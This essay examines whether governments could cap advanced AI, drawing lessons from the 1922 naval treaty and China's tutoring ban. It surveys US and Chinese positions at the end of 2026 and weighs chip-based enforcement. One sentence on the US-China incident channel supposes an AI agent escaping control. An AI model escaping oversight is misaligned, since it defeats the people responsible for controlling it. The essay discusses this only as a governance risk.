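Cruisers had become the problem because the Washington treaty limited their size, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but not their number. Within a few years all five navies were building cruisers up to the size limit. The competition also moved to aircraft carriers, which the treaty capped generously. The United States and Japan each converted two unfinished capital ships into carriers, and both Japanese ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Governments had capped the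 ships that admirals valued most in 1922, and part of the money went into the type that would replace them. A cap on AI training runs could similarly push money into whatever it left out, such as reinforcement learning.

In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan also capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building until the end of 1936. Japanese nationalists considered the ratios humiliating, and one of them shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who later died of the wound. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan secretly began building *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

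Still, the three rivals built almost no battleships for about fifteen years, which saved them a great deal of money. The agreement lasted until one government no longer preferred the fixed ratio to a race.

The naval treaty's ratio would be hard to reproduce for AI. The treaty kept each country roughly where it stood, but a capability threshold above today's best models would let Chinese companies catch up. It would do the same for Meta, but Washington would object to the Chinese gains. A low cap on training would preserve the American lead, and Beijing would make the same complaint that Japanese nationalists did.

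### China's ban on for-profit tutoring

In July 2021 the Chinese government largely closed the domestic tutoring industry, which analysts valued at more than $100 billion. Companies that taught school subjects to children in the nine years of compulsory education had to become non-profit. They could no longer raise money on the stock market, accept foreign capital, or teach those subjects at weekends or during school holidays. Officials wanted to reduce pressure on children and the cost of raising them.

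TAL Education, a large company, lost about 70% of its market value in a day. The founder of its competitor New Oriental said his company had dismissed 60,000 people that year and that its revenue had fallen by 80%. The education ministry reported that the number of tutoring centres had dropped from about 124,000 to fewer than 10,000 by early 2022. Shareholders got no compensation.

The government had more trouble reducing demand. Many parents secretly hired private tutors, often at higher prices. New Oriental moved into other kinds of classes and sold groceries through live video, and by 2024 its revenue had returned to its 2021 level. Enforcement had also loosened by then.

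A state that is determined enough can suppress a large and profitable industry within months. The United States would find this harder, because companies can sue, Congress has to pass laws, and voters can remove the people who passed them. But the Chinese leadership can lift a ban by directive just as it can impose one, perhaps secretly, so a Chinese promise to stop might reassure Washington less than an American law would reassure Beijing.

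Tutoring was a race too, since parents paid for it largely because other parents did, and places at the best universities were limited. The Chinese government had authority over every family and could stop them all at once, while nobody has such authority over both China and the United States. Closing the tutoring companies also gave no foreign country an advantage.

In 2021, China banned bitcoin mining, the use of computers to earn digital currency. Many miners shipped their machines abroad, and the United States soon had the largest share of the world's mining. Chinese leaders could tolerate that loss because bitcoin added little to national power. They have described AI very differently since at least 2017, when a government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

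### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

The US government has chosen voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the accord doesn't restrict superintelligence, because it uses the term as Trump does, to mean AI in general.

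The accord asks developers of frontier models to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and report to an independent committee of their board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories accept that governments may eventually turn these measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

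Trump has rejected international rules more firmly than domestic ones. The week before the accord, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared at the United Nations that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". Trump told the same meeting that he opposed any international scheme to govern AI. He repeated this in Shenzhen on 19 November, when he met China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit of Pacific economies. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

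The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some limited steps. After Xi visited Washington in September, both announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs. An incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. The channel doesn't limit what either may build, but limits can follow such arrangements. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their missiles in 1972.

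In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence, but did not discuss its definition. If so, they did not address the hardest part of a ban, which is defining superintelligence.

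Britain plans to seek a compact through the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The G20's main attraction is that it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, so Trump could block a compact there, much as oil producers blocked a cap on plastics.

China officially calls for control of AI while planning for its rapid growth. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative says that AI should always remain under human control, but also objects to countries using technological monopolies to obstruct others' AI development. In 2025 China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and its cabinet, the State Council, set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2030. None of these documents proposes a cap on AI capability.

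The State Council confirmed the September agreement in nearly the same words as the White House, but wrote "AI" where the Americans wrote "SI" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The state news agency Xinhua reported after the Shenzhen meeting that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

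China risks little by asking for coordination while the United States refuses, and a country that is behind would gain from slowing the leader. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence that China would stop its own companies, but an American president who wanted to test the offer could start from them.

### Can governments use chips to enforce a limit?

Frontier AI depends on fewer suppliers than almost any other profitable industry. TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print their finest circuits. Miotti adds that large data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. A handful of governments could count new AI chips as they left the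 factory, whereas whaling inspectors had to watch ships across an ocean and a cap on plastic would have to cover plants in dozens of countries.

The record of American export controls is less encouraging. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research organisation, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s and could be connected, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. Chinese companies have also rented computing power in other countries. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres only in November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi.

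Chip controls may work better under a treaty. Smugglers who sell chips to China today have little to fear from the Chinese government, which doesn't accept the American rules. If China had agreed to a limit and let inspectors in, its police would be looking for hidden chips too. Hiding a large cluster would also require a building, a power supply and staff who kept quiet.

The United States and its allies can cut off China's supply of the best chips, but China can't do the same to them, so it would need another way to punish an American violation. It could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. China did this in 2025 in response to American tariffs, and ABC News reported that shipments to the United States and other countries fell. Each government can therefore hurt the other's industry, which might make both sides' threats to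 retaliate believable.

Training a model of a given capability takes less compute as algorithms improve, which is a more serious problem. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate, in about six years the sixteen chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could train, in about a year, a model that would take 10^28 FLOP to train today. Miotti worries that terrorists and other small groups could eventually build such systems.

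Even if a ban slowed research, counting chips would probably work for years rather than decades unless governments also restricted research into better algorithms, though nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs. No company dominates the development of algorithms as TSMC dominates the manufacture of advanced chips. Researchers can develop algorithms in any country and send them abroad in a file.

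China is also trying to end its dependence on foreign suppliers. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the H200, an older Nvidia chip, is the best that China may buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies have ordered few because they are building their own. He thinks Chinese companies are "probably many years behind", a view that suits defenders of the controls. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a type of chipmaking machine that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips.

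Amodei wants the United States to seek international coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Export controls can help coordination, since a country with few chips has more to gain from a deal, but they can also hinder it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a larger gap makes the country behind harder to persuade. Each year of controls also gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. The United States could offer to sell China better chips for use in inspected data centres in return for a shared limit on training, but that offer will be worth less to China once it can make comparable chips itself.
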